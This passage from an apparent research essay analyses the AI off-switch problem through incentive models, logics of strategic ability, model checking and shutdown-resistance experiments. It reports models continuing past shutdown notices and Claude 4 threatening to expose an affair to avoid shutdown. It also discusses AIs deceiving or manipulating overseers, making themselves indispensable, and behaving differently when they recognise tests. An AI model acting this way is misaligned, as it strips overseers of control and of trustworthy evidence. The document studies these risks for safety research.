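β helps predict what R will do, as do the models of bounded rationality in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, whereas the limits *k* and *b* are conditions on the switch and don't depend on R's opinion of H.

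A designer has to consider both accidental shutdowns and the demands on H, because reducing one can increase the other. Suppose H pulls the lever by accident in 5 per cent of cases, and the designer adds a confirmation step between the key and the lever. If H also confirms by accident 5 per cent of the time, independently of the first error, accidental shutdowns fall to 0.25 per cent. But the procedure now needs a third rule, which reaches the limit of *k* = 3. If confirming uses 1 unit of H's budget, the procedure needs 6 units in total and the budget is 5, so the switch no longer meets the requirement.

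## When the incentive verdict and the ability verdict conflict

### Four combinations

Having a reason to resist shutdown is independent of being able to resist it, so there are four combinations, and the off-switch game provides an example of each. In the worked case, where R assigns a 0.6 probability to the act being good, R has a reason to bypass H if β is 50 but not if β is 0. Whether R can bypass H depends on the moves available to it in the game structure.

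| | R can bypass H | R cannot bypass H |
|---|---|---|
| no reason to resist (β = 0) | R waits, but could act without asking | R waits |
| reason to resist (β = 50) | R bypasses H | R waits, though bypassing would be worth 0.5 more |

R waits in three of the four cases, so an observer cannot tell from the waiting alone which of the three applies. The difference matters, since an R that waits only because it trusts H's judgement will stop if it loses that trust, and one that waits only because it cannot bypass H will stop once it can.

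Observed resistance can also be ambiguous. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted by going on to answer further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. They were evidently able to get round the script, but it is less clear that they had a reason to resist once they understood what people wanted. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

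### A passenger who should not have a switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving.

Suppose that continuing the trip is worth 10 if the car works properly, and that the car assigns probability 0.01 to a fault that would make continuing worth −500. Ignoring the passenger is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. The incentive to defer, Δ, depends on how often the passenger makes the right choice and on how bad the car thinks a fault would be:

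| Passenger | Chance of choosing correctly | Δ if a fault makes the trip worth −500 | Δ if a fault makes the trip worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| toddler | 0.5 | −2.45 | −4.9 |
| adult | 0.95 | 4.26 | −0.4 |

With the larger loss, the car ignores the toddler and obeys the adult, as most people would want. But ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false whether H is the toddler or the adult, because the car can ignore either. Relying on Δ alone is dangerous because, as the last column shows, a car that badly underestimates the harm from a fault overrules even an adult who is right 95 per cent of the time.

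Part of the conflict disappears if the formula names the right person. The requirement might be that a parent with a remote control can stop the car and the toddler cannot:

⟨⟨parent⟩⟩F *off* ∧ ¬⟨⟨toddler⟩⟩F *off*

This works if the designer can say in advance who is competent, but it fails when a parent is drunk or has lost the signal. The car could account for this when it estimates Δ, but the formula gives the parent the same power in every condition.

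### A switch that the AI cannot touch

Suppose H's switch cuts the power directly and R can't interfere with it. Then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is true for as long as R runs. R proposes an act that would harm H and describes it as harmless, so H allows it. R has prevented shutdown without removing any of H's moves.

The requirement that H know how to stop exactly the harmful acts covers this kind of deception, because H can meet it only with information R does not control. The University of York makes a similar point about systems that recommend prison sentences. A judge can check a recommendation against case law, but if all the relevant knowledge comes from the system, human control may be illusory and people may just click "OK".

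Pressure is harder to express than deception. If R frightens H or exploits H's affection for it, H may know what R is doing and still not press. The formula remains true because H still has the move. The modeller could delete *press* from H's moves after a successful threat, but would then need a psychological theory of when people give in.

An R with good intentions can still have a reason to manipulate H. Carey and Everitt give an example with a robot that, as in the off-switch game, maximises H's utility while uncertain what H wants. H prefers one of three options and reports which. If R manipulates H, the report may shift by one place, and R can correct for the shift. When R is fairly confident that it knows how manipulation affects the report, its best policy is to manipulate H and then apply the correction, which gives an expected utility above 2/3. If R is wrong about the effect, H's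 utility is −2/3. If R had left H alone and followed the report, H's utility would have been 2/3 in either case.

*The Veto Variable* argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare rules out destroying people but not managing their power to intervene. Usually only a few people hold that power, so manipulating them barely lowers the sum of everyone's welfare, and it can leave a veto "preserved in form but never exercisable in force". The argument assumes that R regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. It does not apply to an R that treats H's decisions as evidence, if R's beliefs are well calibrated and H is rational enough.

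### An AI that is too useful to stop

R can also make shutdown unattractive. Suppose it has taken over a city's electricity network, and nobody else can run it. R now wants to do something that would leave H with a utility of −10, where 0 is a neutral outcome. Shutting R down would cause a blackout and leave H with −50, so a rational, well-informed H allows the act.

Both verdicts on this switch are favourable. H can press it, so the ability formula is true. R also has no reason to bypass H, because it expects H to allow the act. The problem doesn't show up in the off-switch game, which sets the utility of the off state to 0. Relative to the blackout, the act has a utility of +40, but it looks good only because R has made the alternative worse.

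An ability formula can describe the loss if the modeller adds a label for it. Let *powered* be true while the city has electricity. The requirement

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F(*off* ∧ *powered*)

means that H can always bring about a state in which R is off and the lights are on. To keep this true, the city needs a second way of running the network, and it must need no help from R. The modeller also has to think of every service that people might come to depend on.

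The manual backup may decay. The University of York notes that people lose skills they rarely use, as may happen to drivers of highly automated cars. Engineers who have not run the network by hand for ten years may no longer be able to, even though the manual controls still work and the model still includes manual operation as an available move.

### The best case for each approach

The argument for studying incentives is strongest when R is very capable. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will take pre-emptive steps against any possible interference, which may include moves that no model includes. Those omissions matter much less if R has no reason to resist.

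The argument for studying abilities is strongest when people know little about R's objective or expect it to change, since an ability guarantee does not depend on that objective. For example, the adult in the car would be safer with a brake that works regardless of how the car assesses its passenger. Engineers can also inspect a power cable more easily than a trained network's preferences.

The incentive and ability verdicts may not be independent safeguards, because an R with a reason to resist will search for a way round the switch. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that R has a reason to resist after all, and a 10 per cent chance that R will find a way round the switch. Multiplying gives a risk of 0.5 per cent. But if the 10 per cent comes from tests in which R made no effort to escape, it is too low. If an R with a reason to resist would succeed half the time, the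 risk is 2.5 per cent. For a lift or a factory robot, whose moves engineers can list with some confidence, an ability guarantee may be enough. For an AI that writes and runs its own programs, no list is likely to be complete, so its incentives matter more, and the formula is mainly useful for finding gaps that the model already contains.

### When shutdown is unwanted or expensive

Thorstad objects to treating compliance with shutdown as always desirable. Arguments about human extinction depend on whether R shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Resistance in other circumstances may be harmless or even desirable. Thorstad also drops the requirement that R never cause its own shutdown, since an R that is about to do great harm might rightly encourage people to stop it.

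An ability formula can reflect this narrower aim:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*danger* → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*)

H must be able to turn R off whenever R's actions would lead to catastrophe. In practice, a switch that works only in dangerous states needs something to detect the danger, and if R is the detector, R decides whether H has a switch. It may be simpler to let a competent operator turn R off at any time and rely on the operator's judgement about when to do so.

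The objection also affects the analysis of incentives. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that this result concerns R's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to.

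A request can change R's preference because it is evidence. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to R unless it causes a catastrophe, which is worth −1,000. If R puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 0.05, continuing is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, and R would rather shut down. The request has this effect only if R gives catastrophe enough weight and believes H has grounds for making it. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects R to resist must show that one of these conditions fails, and that Thornley's theorem does not show this.

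Thorstad also complains that existing solutions impose a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. The main example is a method by Cullen and colleagues, which trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by postponing shutdown. In a small grid world, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can gain three more steps by pressing a button. If the best short run yields one coin and the best long run yields two, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while the trained agent chooses between the runs at random and averages 1.5. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the trained agent would average 50.5. The method's own measure of usefulness compares each run only with others of the same length, so the trained agent still gets the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from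 usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Guaranteeing an ability can also lower the expected payoff. In the worked case with β = 50, removing *bypass* lowers it from 2 to 1.5. With β = 10, removing *bypass* doesn't change the payoff, because R would have waited anyway. Making R uncertain enough to defer also loses value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that, for a given incentive to defer, this loss is larger when R has more acts to choose from.

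### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A definition with several conditions can cover cases that neither an incentive nor an ability covers alone. Carey and Everitt judge the indifference methods by shutdown instructability, which combines three conditions: R obeys every shutdown request, H is vigilant enough to request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, and R is cautious, so that shutdown leaves H with an expected utility of at least 0.

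The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Each person is equally likely to value the conversation or not. Continuing is worth 1 to someone who values it and −1 to someone who does not. Shutdown is always worth 0, so every policy is cautious. People ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they do not value the conversation, unless it manipulates them, in which case they ask it to stop exactly when they do.

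| Chatbot's policy | Obedient? | Is the person vigilant? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the person alone and obey | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| manipulate and obey | yes | no | −1/2 |
| manipulate and do the opposite of what the person asks | no | yes | 1/2 |

A chatbot that manipulates people and then obeys them does harm, because people who dislike the conversation ask for more of it. If the chatbot manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask, the two reversals cancel out, and it stops whenever stopping is better. The person then never needs to request shutdown, so they count as vigilant by default. Carey and Everitt call such a policy *shutdown aligned* because it shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone asks.

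Every shutdown instructable policy is provably beneficial, meaning that it gives H an expected utility of at least 0. The proof divides H's possible situations into two groups. In the first, H would be better off if R shut down. A vigilant H then requests shutdown and an obedient R complies, so H gets the utility of shutdown. In the second, letting R continue is at least as good for H as shutdown. Averaged over both groups, H therefore does at least as well as if R always shut down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down would give H an expected utility of at least 0, so the policy does too.

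Vigilance, caution and obedience are all needed. The chatbot that manipulates people but obeys them lacks vigilance, and the AI that runs the electricity network lacks caution. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate people but never stops when asked lacks obedience. If its conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, its expected utility is −1, even though people ask it to stop at the right times.

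The definition still permits some manipulation. If an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, a vigilant H need not stop it as long as the benefits outweigh the harm. Vigilance also depends on H as much as on R, so a policy may be shutdown instructable with an expert operator but not with a careless one.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any given utility function subject to the three conditions and returns a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But they point out that it is hard to apply, because vigilance and caution refer to H's true utility function, and a designer who could write that down could simply have R maximise it. They suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of H, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

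### What happens if people change their minds

The chatbot that reverses people's requests has the same expected utility as the one that respects them, but the two can differ if people's values change. Suppose people now care only about being obeyed, which is worth 1, while being disobeyed is worth −1. The respectful chatbot then gets 1 and the reversing chatbot gets −1. The reversing chatbot does worse than one that always shuts down, which would get 0 on average because people ask for shutdown half the time.

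The reversing chatbot therefore fails the change-of-mind test credited to Turner, which Carey and Everitt call non-obstruction. They prove in Theorem 14 that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. This result largely confirms Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

One direction of the proof repeats the argument about benefit. R's response to a request does not depend on why H made it, so an obedient R remains obedient after the change, and vigilance still holds by assumption. H therefore does at least as well as under shutdown.

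Carey and Everitt prove the converse by choosing values for H that heavily penalize any lapse. Suppose R's work is worth 10 to H, but with probability 0.001 H requests shutdown and R ignores the request. If an ignored request has utility −20,000 for H, then H's expected utility from R is 9.99 − 20, or about −10, and shutdown would have been better. If R would ignore only requests that H currently never makes, the proof also changes H's behaviour so that H makes one. The construction for a lapse in vigilance is similar, and assigns a large loss whenever R continues although H should have stopped it.

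The theorem does not include caution because non-obstruction only compares R with shutdown. An AI that has made itself indispensable can therefore satisfy non-obstruction by making shutdown worse.

### Which conditions a formula can express

Obedience is the easiest of the three to translate. The formula for obeying the button expresses obedience if one restricts R to its actual policy and leaves H free. If chance is involved, a probabilistic version must require probability 1 instead of certainty.

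Vigilance is defined by comparing expected utilities, which ATL does not contain. The modeller could calculate them separately and attach the label *should stop* to states where shutdown would be better given what H knows. These labels depend on R's policy, so the modeller has to recalculate them whenever the policy changes. Vigilance then means that H presses in every labelled state, which is a claim about what H does. The claim that H *can* press in every labelled state is almost always true, because H could press at every opportunity.

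Expressing caution also requires utilities. With a label for outcomes worse than neutral, a formula could require that shutdown never lead to one, but this is stricter than caution. For example, a shutdown worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.8, so it is cautious, but it violates the formula.

No single ability formula expresses non-obstruction, because non-obstruction refers to many utility functions. The two ideas are still closely related, since H's abilities do not depend on H's values. If H can turn R off in the next step, H can obtain the outcome of shutdown, whatever H values. Non-obstruction requires H to do at least as well as shutdown given H's actual behaviour, which is why Theorem 14 requires vigilance.

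### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi avoids H's true utility function by giving R four objectives that a designer might measure directly, with the task in fifth place:

1. Deference: R gets 1 for waiting for H's decision and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: R loses utility if it changes the expected availability of the off switch.
3. Truthfulness: R gets 1 if everything it tells H is true and −1 otherwise.
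4. Reversibility: R loses utility if its action changes how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Usefulness: R gets the ordinary payoff of the task, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

R maximises a weighted sum of these with decreasing weights α₁ to α₅. Let *m* be the smallest loss above zero that the fourth objective can impose. The weights must satisfy three further conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅
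- α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₄ > 2*B*α₅/*m*

With *B* = 10 and *m* = 0.1, the weights 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 are sufficient. If R switches from bypassing H to waiting, the deference term rises by 2 × 340 = 680. R loses at most 440 on truthfulness, 210 on reversibility and 20 on the task, so it gains at least 10. Similar comparisons show that R gains by replacing a lie with a true statement and by choosing the message with the least impact.

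Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a single round, an optimal R always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, minimises its impact and otherwise pursues the task. The theorem assumes that R can always wait, that the task payoffs are bounded and that R optimises the five terms exactly. It also assumes that the switch works, because whatever state follows when R waits and H replies "off" counts as a shutdown state. A faulty switch would therefore count as working unless the modeller defined *off* independently.

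H's competence makes no difference to the result. An R with these objectives would therefore wait for the toddler's decision in the car, even though waiting is worth 2.45 and continuing is worth 4.9. It would also ask H about an act that it knew to be harmful instead of switching itself off. Thorstad would count both as drawbacks of demanding deference in all circumstances. Nayebi accepts such drawbacks in return for a guarantee that does not depend on R's opinion of H.

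A second theorem allows for errors in R's learned model and in its planning. With the weights above, the probability that R acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most about 1.1 × (planning error + 4 × model error). If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 5.5 per cent. But the weighted sum can reach about 1,000 in size, so an error of 0.01 is only one part in 100,000 of that. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

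### Corrigible but harmful, beneficial but uncontrolled

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to H are logically independent, using two small examples. In the first, the act is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, and H always allows the act. An R that waits, tells the truth and then does as H says is corrigible, but H ends up with −2. In the second, the act is worth a small positive amount, such as 0.5, and shutdown is worth 0. An R that disables the switch and acts is beneficial but not corrigible.

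The harmful example violates vigilance, because H allows an act that is worse than shutdown, and caution, because shutdown itself is worse than neutral. Nayebi shows that when both conditions hold, an R with the five objectives meets Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability, so their proof applies and H's expected utility is at least 0.

In the beneficial example, H receives 0.5 but could not have stopped R if the act had been worth −10, so good results do not demonstrate control.

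### Matching the question to the statement

| The designer's question | The statement that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does R, with its present beliefs, have a reason to let H decide? | Δ > 0 |
| Can H stop R, whatever R's goals are? | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* |
| Will H always have that power? | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* |
| Is the switch out of the wrong person's reach? | ¬⟨⟨toddler⟩⟩F *off* |
| Can H stop exactly the harmful acts without trusting R? | H knows a uniform strategy for F *off* ↔ *harmful* |
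| Can H stop R without a blackout? | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F(*off* ∧ *powered*) |
| Does R's present policy respect every request? | obedience |
| Will H make the request when it matters? | vigilance |
| Has R made itself too useful to stop? | caution |
| Would H still do at least as well as under shutdown after a change of values? | non-obstruction |
| Is H better off than in a neutral outcome, on average? | expected utility for H above 0 |

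## Checking a shutdown property and testing the model behind it

Given a game structure for a system and a requirement such as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, a program called a model checker can determine whether the game structure satisfies the requirement. Whether the result also holds for the real system depends on how well the game structure describes that system, which the model checker cannot determine.

### How the check works

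The backward check described earlier rests on a single operation, which Alur and colleagues call Pre. For a coalition C and a set of states S, Pre(C, S) is the set of states from which C can force the next state to be in S. To check ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, the program starts with the off states as S and adds Pre(H, S) until S stops growing. In the off-switch game, S grows as follows:

| Round | with bypass | without bypass |
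|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off |
| 1 | off, asked | off, asked |
| 2 | no change | off, asked, start |
| 3 | finished | no change |

The round in which a state joins is the largest number of steps H needs from that state, which is one from *asked* and two from *start*. If the program also records the move that allowed each state to join, it produces a strategy for H, which here is "press in *asked*".

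For "always", the set shrinks instead. To check ⟨⟨R⟩⟩G¬*off*, the program starts with the three states in which R is running and removes those from which R cannot be sure of staying in the set. With bypass, it removes only *asked*, where H may press. Without bypass, it removes *asked* and then *start*, because once *asked* is gone, waiting and quitting both lead out of the set. In that case, R can force its own survival only from *acted*.

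The program checks nested formulas from the inside out. For ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* in the game without bypass, it first finds that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true in *start*, *asked* and *off*. It then removes every state from which play might leave this set. It removes *asked* first, because H may allow the act, and then *start*, because R may wait. Only *off* remains, so the formula is false in *start*.

### What the check costs

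For ATL with full information, the program examines each transition at most once for each part of the formula, so the time needed is proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The off-switch game has only seven transitions, but the number grows quickly with the number of players. If ten AIs each have four moves, every state has about a million combinations of moves. The number of states can grow just as fast, since twenty components that are each on or off give about a million states.

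Other checks are harder even when the model lists every transition. Most of the results in this table come from *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, and the result on equilibria comes from Gutierrez and colleagues.

| What the program checks | Cost |
|---|---|
| ATL, full information | proportional to transitions × formula length |
| ATL, uniform strategies without memory | polynomial time, given a solver for NP problems |
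| ATL\*, strategies without memory | polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time |
| ATL\*, full information and memory | doubly exponential time |
| Nash equilibria, any goals in standard temporal logic | doubly exponential time |
| ATL, limited information and perfect memory | undecidable |

Doubly exponential growth soon becomes unmanageable, since 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4 billion and 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case. Bulling and colleagues could only conjecture that model checking is undecidable for ATL with limited information and perfect memory. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) then proved this by building game structures that imitate the steps of an arbitrary computer program. Equilibrium checking is also undecidable when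 players have limited information.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that checking is still possible when the players' observations form a hierarchy, in which each player sees everything that the next one sees. A supervisor and an operator could meet this condition, and a single operator always does. A designer can also put H's memory into the model. An operator who tries all 10,000 codes on a keypad needs to remember only which code comes next. If the model includes a counter that shows the operator that code, a strategy without memory is enough. This enlarges the model to 100 million states, with 10,000 counter readings for each of the 10,000 possible codes.

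Uniform strategies are harder to find because H's move in one state fixes H's move in every state that looks the same to H. The program therefore can't build the strategy one state at a time, the way it can with full information. Testing a complete strategy is still quick. If a designer supplies the instructions to be posted beside the switch, the program only has to check that they work.

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, search for natural strategies, the short lists of rules described in an earlier section. Trying every list soon becomes impractical. With five labels, three logical connectives, four moves and a complexity limit of 3, their bound on the number of candidates is already of the order of 8.6 billion. They therefore have a language model propose a strategy, which a conventional model checker accepts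 only if it works. The method reached the right outcome in 92 per cent of test cases, on models with up to 50 states. An accepted strategy proves that H can stop R, but a failed search does not prove that H cannot, because the language model may have missed a strategy that works.

### When the AI is an arbitrary program

Checking ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* always finishes because a game structure has finitely many states. Nayebi considers arbitrary agent programs instead, such as one that an attacker has altered. He proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and environment, whether the program has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

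The proof relies on the halting problem: no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program P, we can build an agent that idles while P runs and commits a violation if P stops. A procedure that could always determine whether such an agent will ever commit a violation would also determine whether P stops, so no such procedure exists. Nayebi shows that detecting violations remains undecidable for agents that can consult the results of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AIs.

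The theorem still allows some shutdown guarantees. It rules out a single procedure for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. It also concerns what R will do. Checking ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* does not require predicting that, because the formula covers every move R has in the model. If a button cuts the power whatever R computes, H can stop even the agent built from P.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could list all their states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

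Nayebi makes an exception for finite horizons. To check whether a violation can occur within a fixed number of steps, one can in principle examine every possible run. Nayebi states that a randomised procedure can perform this check in polynomial time without revealing private information such as a company's model weights.

This speed is doubtful for arbitrary agents, because Nayebi counts an agent as safe only if the probability of a violation is exactly zero. If an agent draws 40 random bits and misbehaves on only one combination, a million test runs have about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the violation. In general, proving that no random draw leads to a violation is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and nobody knows a fast method for that. A fast check must therefore assume more about the agent or show only that violations are rare. A finite horizon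 also leaves later steps unchecked, so an agent that first misbehaves at step 1,001 passes a test of 1,000 steps.

### Neural networks and language models

Most model checkers take as input rules that a programmer wrote, but a neural network consists of numbers learned in training. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to check what agents with neural networks can achieve. It studies agents that perceive the world through a network but choose their moves by conventional rules. The method turns the network, the rules and the formula into linear constraints, and a standard solver then looks for a starting state that violates the formula.

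The main example has two aircraft, each with a collision-avoidance system made of nine small neural networks. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes. One formula requires that a pilot can ensure the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after *k* seconds, whatever the other pilot does. The result covers every starting altitude in a given range.

The same method could in principle check a robot that stops when its camera recognises a raised hand. The formula would have to limit the number of steps, because the problem is otherwise undecidable. Language models are far larger than the aircraft networks, and they choose an agent's moves as well as interpreting what it perceives.

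*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only two verify systems of several agents, and neither uses ATL. One combines several robots into a single automaton. The other treats the language model as a component that may produce any output, and checks the system with CTL, an older temporal logic that does not distinguish between players.

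CTL can state that something happens on every run or on some run, which in a game between H and R corresponds to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩. CTL can therefore express the requirement that every press lead to shutdown, but not ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, which depends on which choices belong to H and which to R.

Dantas and colleagues point out that ATL can be checked efficiently only under full information, which is unrealistic for language-model agents because they usually cannot see one another's internal states. This limitation matters less for a simple off switch than for one that H must use to stop only harmful acts. If H's winning strategy is to press the switch regardless of what R is thinking, H doesn't need to see R's internal state.

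A checker can also correctly evaluate the wrong formula. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The test found that 96.1 per cent of the translations were well formed, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. GPT-4o is now an old model, but mistakes of this kind are easy to miss. Someone might translate "people can turn the machine off" as ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩F *off*. This is well formed, and the checker would report it as true even of the machine that can grip its own plug.

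### One omitted move

Suppose an engineer models an AI agent that should ask before it places an order, and lists its moves as *wait* and *quit*. The checker reports that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true at the start. But the engineer has forgotten that one of the agent's tools can place orders without asking. Adding this move to the model gives the original off-switch game, in which the formula is false. The checker's result was correct for the engineer's model, but it couldn't detect that the model was missing a move.

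Omitting one of R's moves is more dangerous than omitting one of H's, because it can make H look more powerful than H is, whereas omitting one of H's moves can only make H look less powerful. Omitting one of R's moves is also easy to do when R has many. If there are twenty ways round a switch and an analyst has an independent 95 per cent chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing all twenty is about 36 per cent.

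In one experiment that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions for users. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes. The experiment used two fairly small models and nobody has replicated its exact figures, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

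Taking the list of moves from the software itself makes omissions less likely. AgentProof, a tool covered in the same survey, extracts a graph of an agent's possible steps from its code and checks it in less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 55 per cent failed a requirement for human approval. But the tool can only analyse workflows that programmers fixed in advance, and most deployed agents choose their next steps as they go.

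A designer can also give R more moves in the model than it is likely to have. If ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true in that model, removing R's extra moves cannot make it false. For example, if H can press the switch in every state, and a press turns R off in the same step whatever R does, then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is still true in every known state no matter how many moves between those states are added for R.

The designer then no longer needs a complete list of R's moves, but must still make sure that R can't reach a state in which the switch fails. Those states include some that are missing from the model, such as one in which a copy of R runs on another computer. Inspecting the hardware and trying to break the system are better ways to find the missing states than further model checking.

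### Experiments on resistance to shutdown

Behavioural experiments record what R actually does. Thorstad describes the maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which three of thirteen models usually continued past a shutdown notice, as the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. An instruction to comply nearly eliminated this in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 needed a much stronger one:

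| Instruction about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 continued |
|---|---|
| comply with it | 72% |
| comply even if it interferes with the current task | 67% |
| give it priority over every other instruction | 2% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining to the models how to comply. They got the same result when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

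In the original experiment, the models had a task to finish and no reason to believe that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. They might have continued because they wanted to keep running, or because they thought finishing the task was the more important instruction. The models complied when they learned that they would be wiped out, which would have given a model that wanted to survive more reason to resist. This suggests that conflicting or unclear instructions explain much of the original behaviour. It does not show that the models would comply if they had a goal of their own that shutdown would prevent them from achieving.

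The rates are less informative about power. If a model answers another problem after the notice in even one run, it had a way to continue, so the formula stating that every notice leads to shutdown is false in that test. A clearer instruction changes the model's policy but not its available moves, so the formula stays false even if the rate falls to 0. The experiment does not show that people had lost control, since the researchers could presumably have ended the program themselves.

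A resistance rate of 0 also doesn't show that a model is unable to resist. The model may have been able to resist but complied in every run, or the researchers may have run too few tests. If a model resisted in 3 per cent of runs on average, 100 runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no resistance.

Thorstad also recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An ability formula would not detect this kind of resistance, because the supervisor was under pressure but could still have shut the model down.

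According to Thorstad, such experiments give little support to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. The maths problems involved no serious harm, the study covered only one task, and most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction to comply came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to extrapolate the rates, but weaker reasons to trust a switch, since a safety requirement may have to hold for the one model in thirteen that behaves differently.

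### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and complies in all of them, but resists half the time when it detects no test. The measured rate of resistance is then 5 per cent, although the rate in real use could be 50 per cent. Recognition can also raise the measured rate, if a model treats the scenario as fiction and plays the part the story seems to require.

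Either way, the rate becomes weaker evidence about motive. A run in which the model gets past a shutdown notice still proves that it could do so in that set-up, whatever it believed was happening. Recognising tests does not directly affect model checking, which does not rely on observing R's behaviour. But it makes omitted moves harder to find, because a model that knows it is being tested may not use every way it has of getting round the switch.
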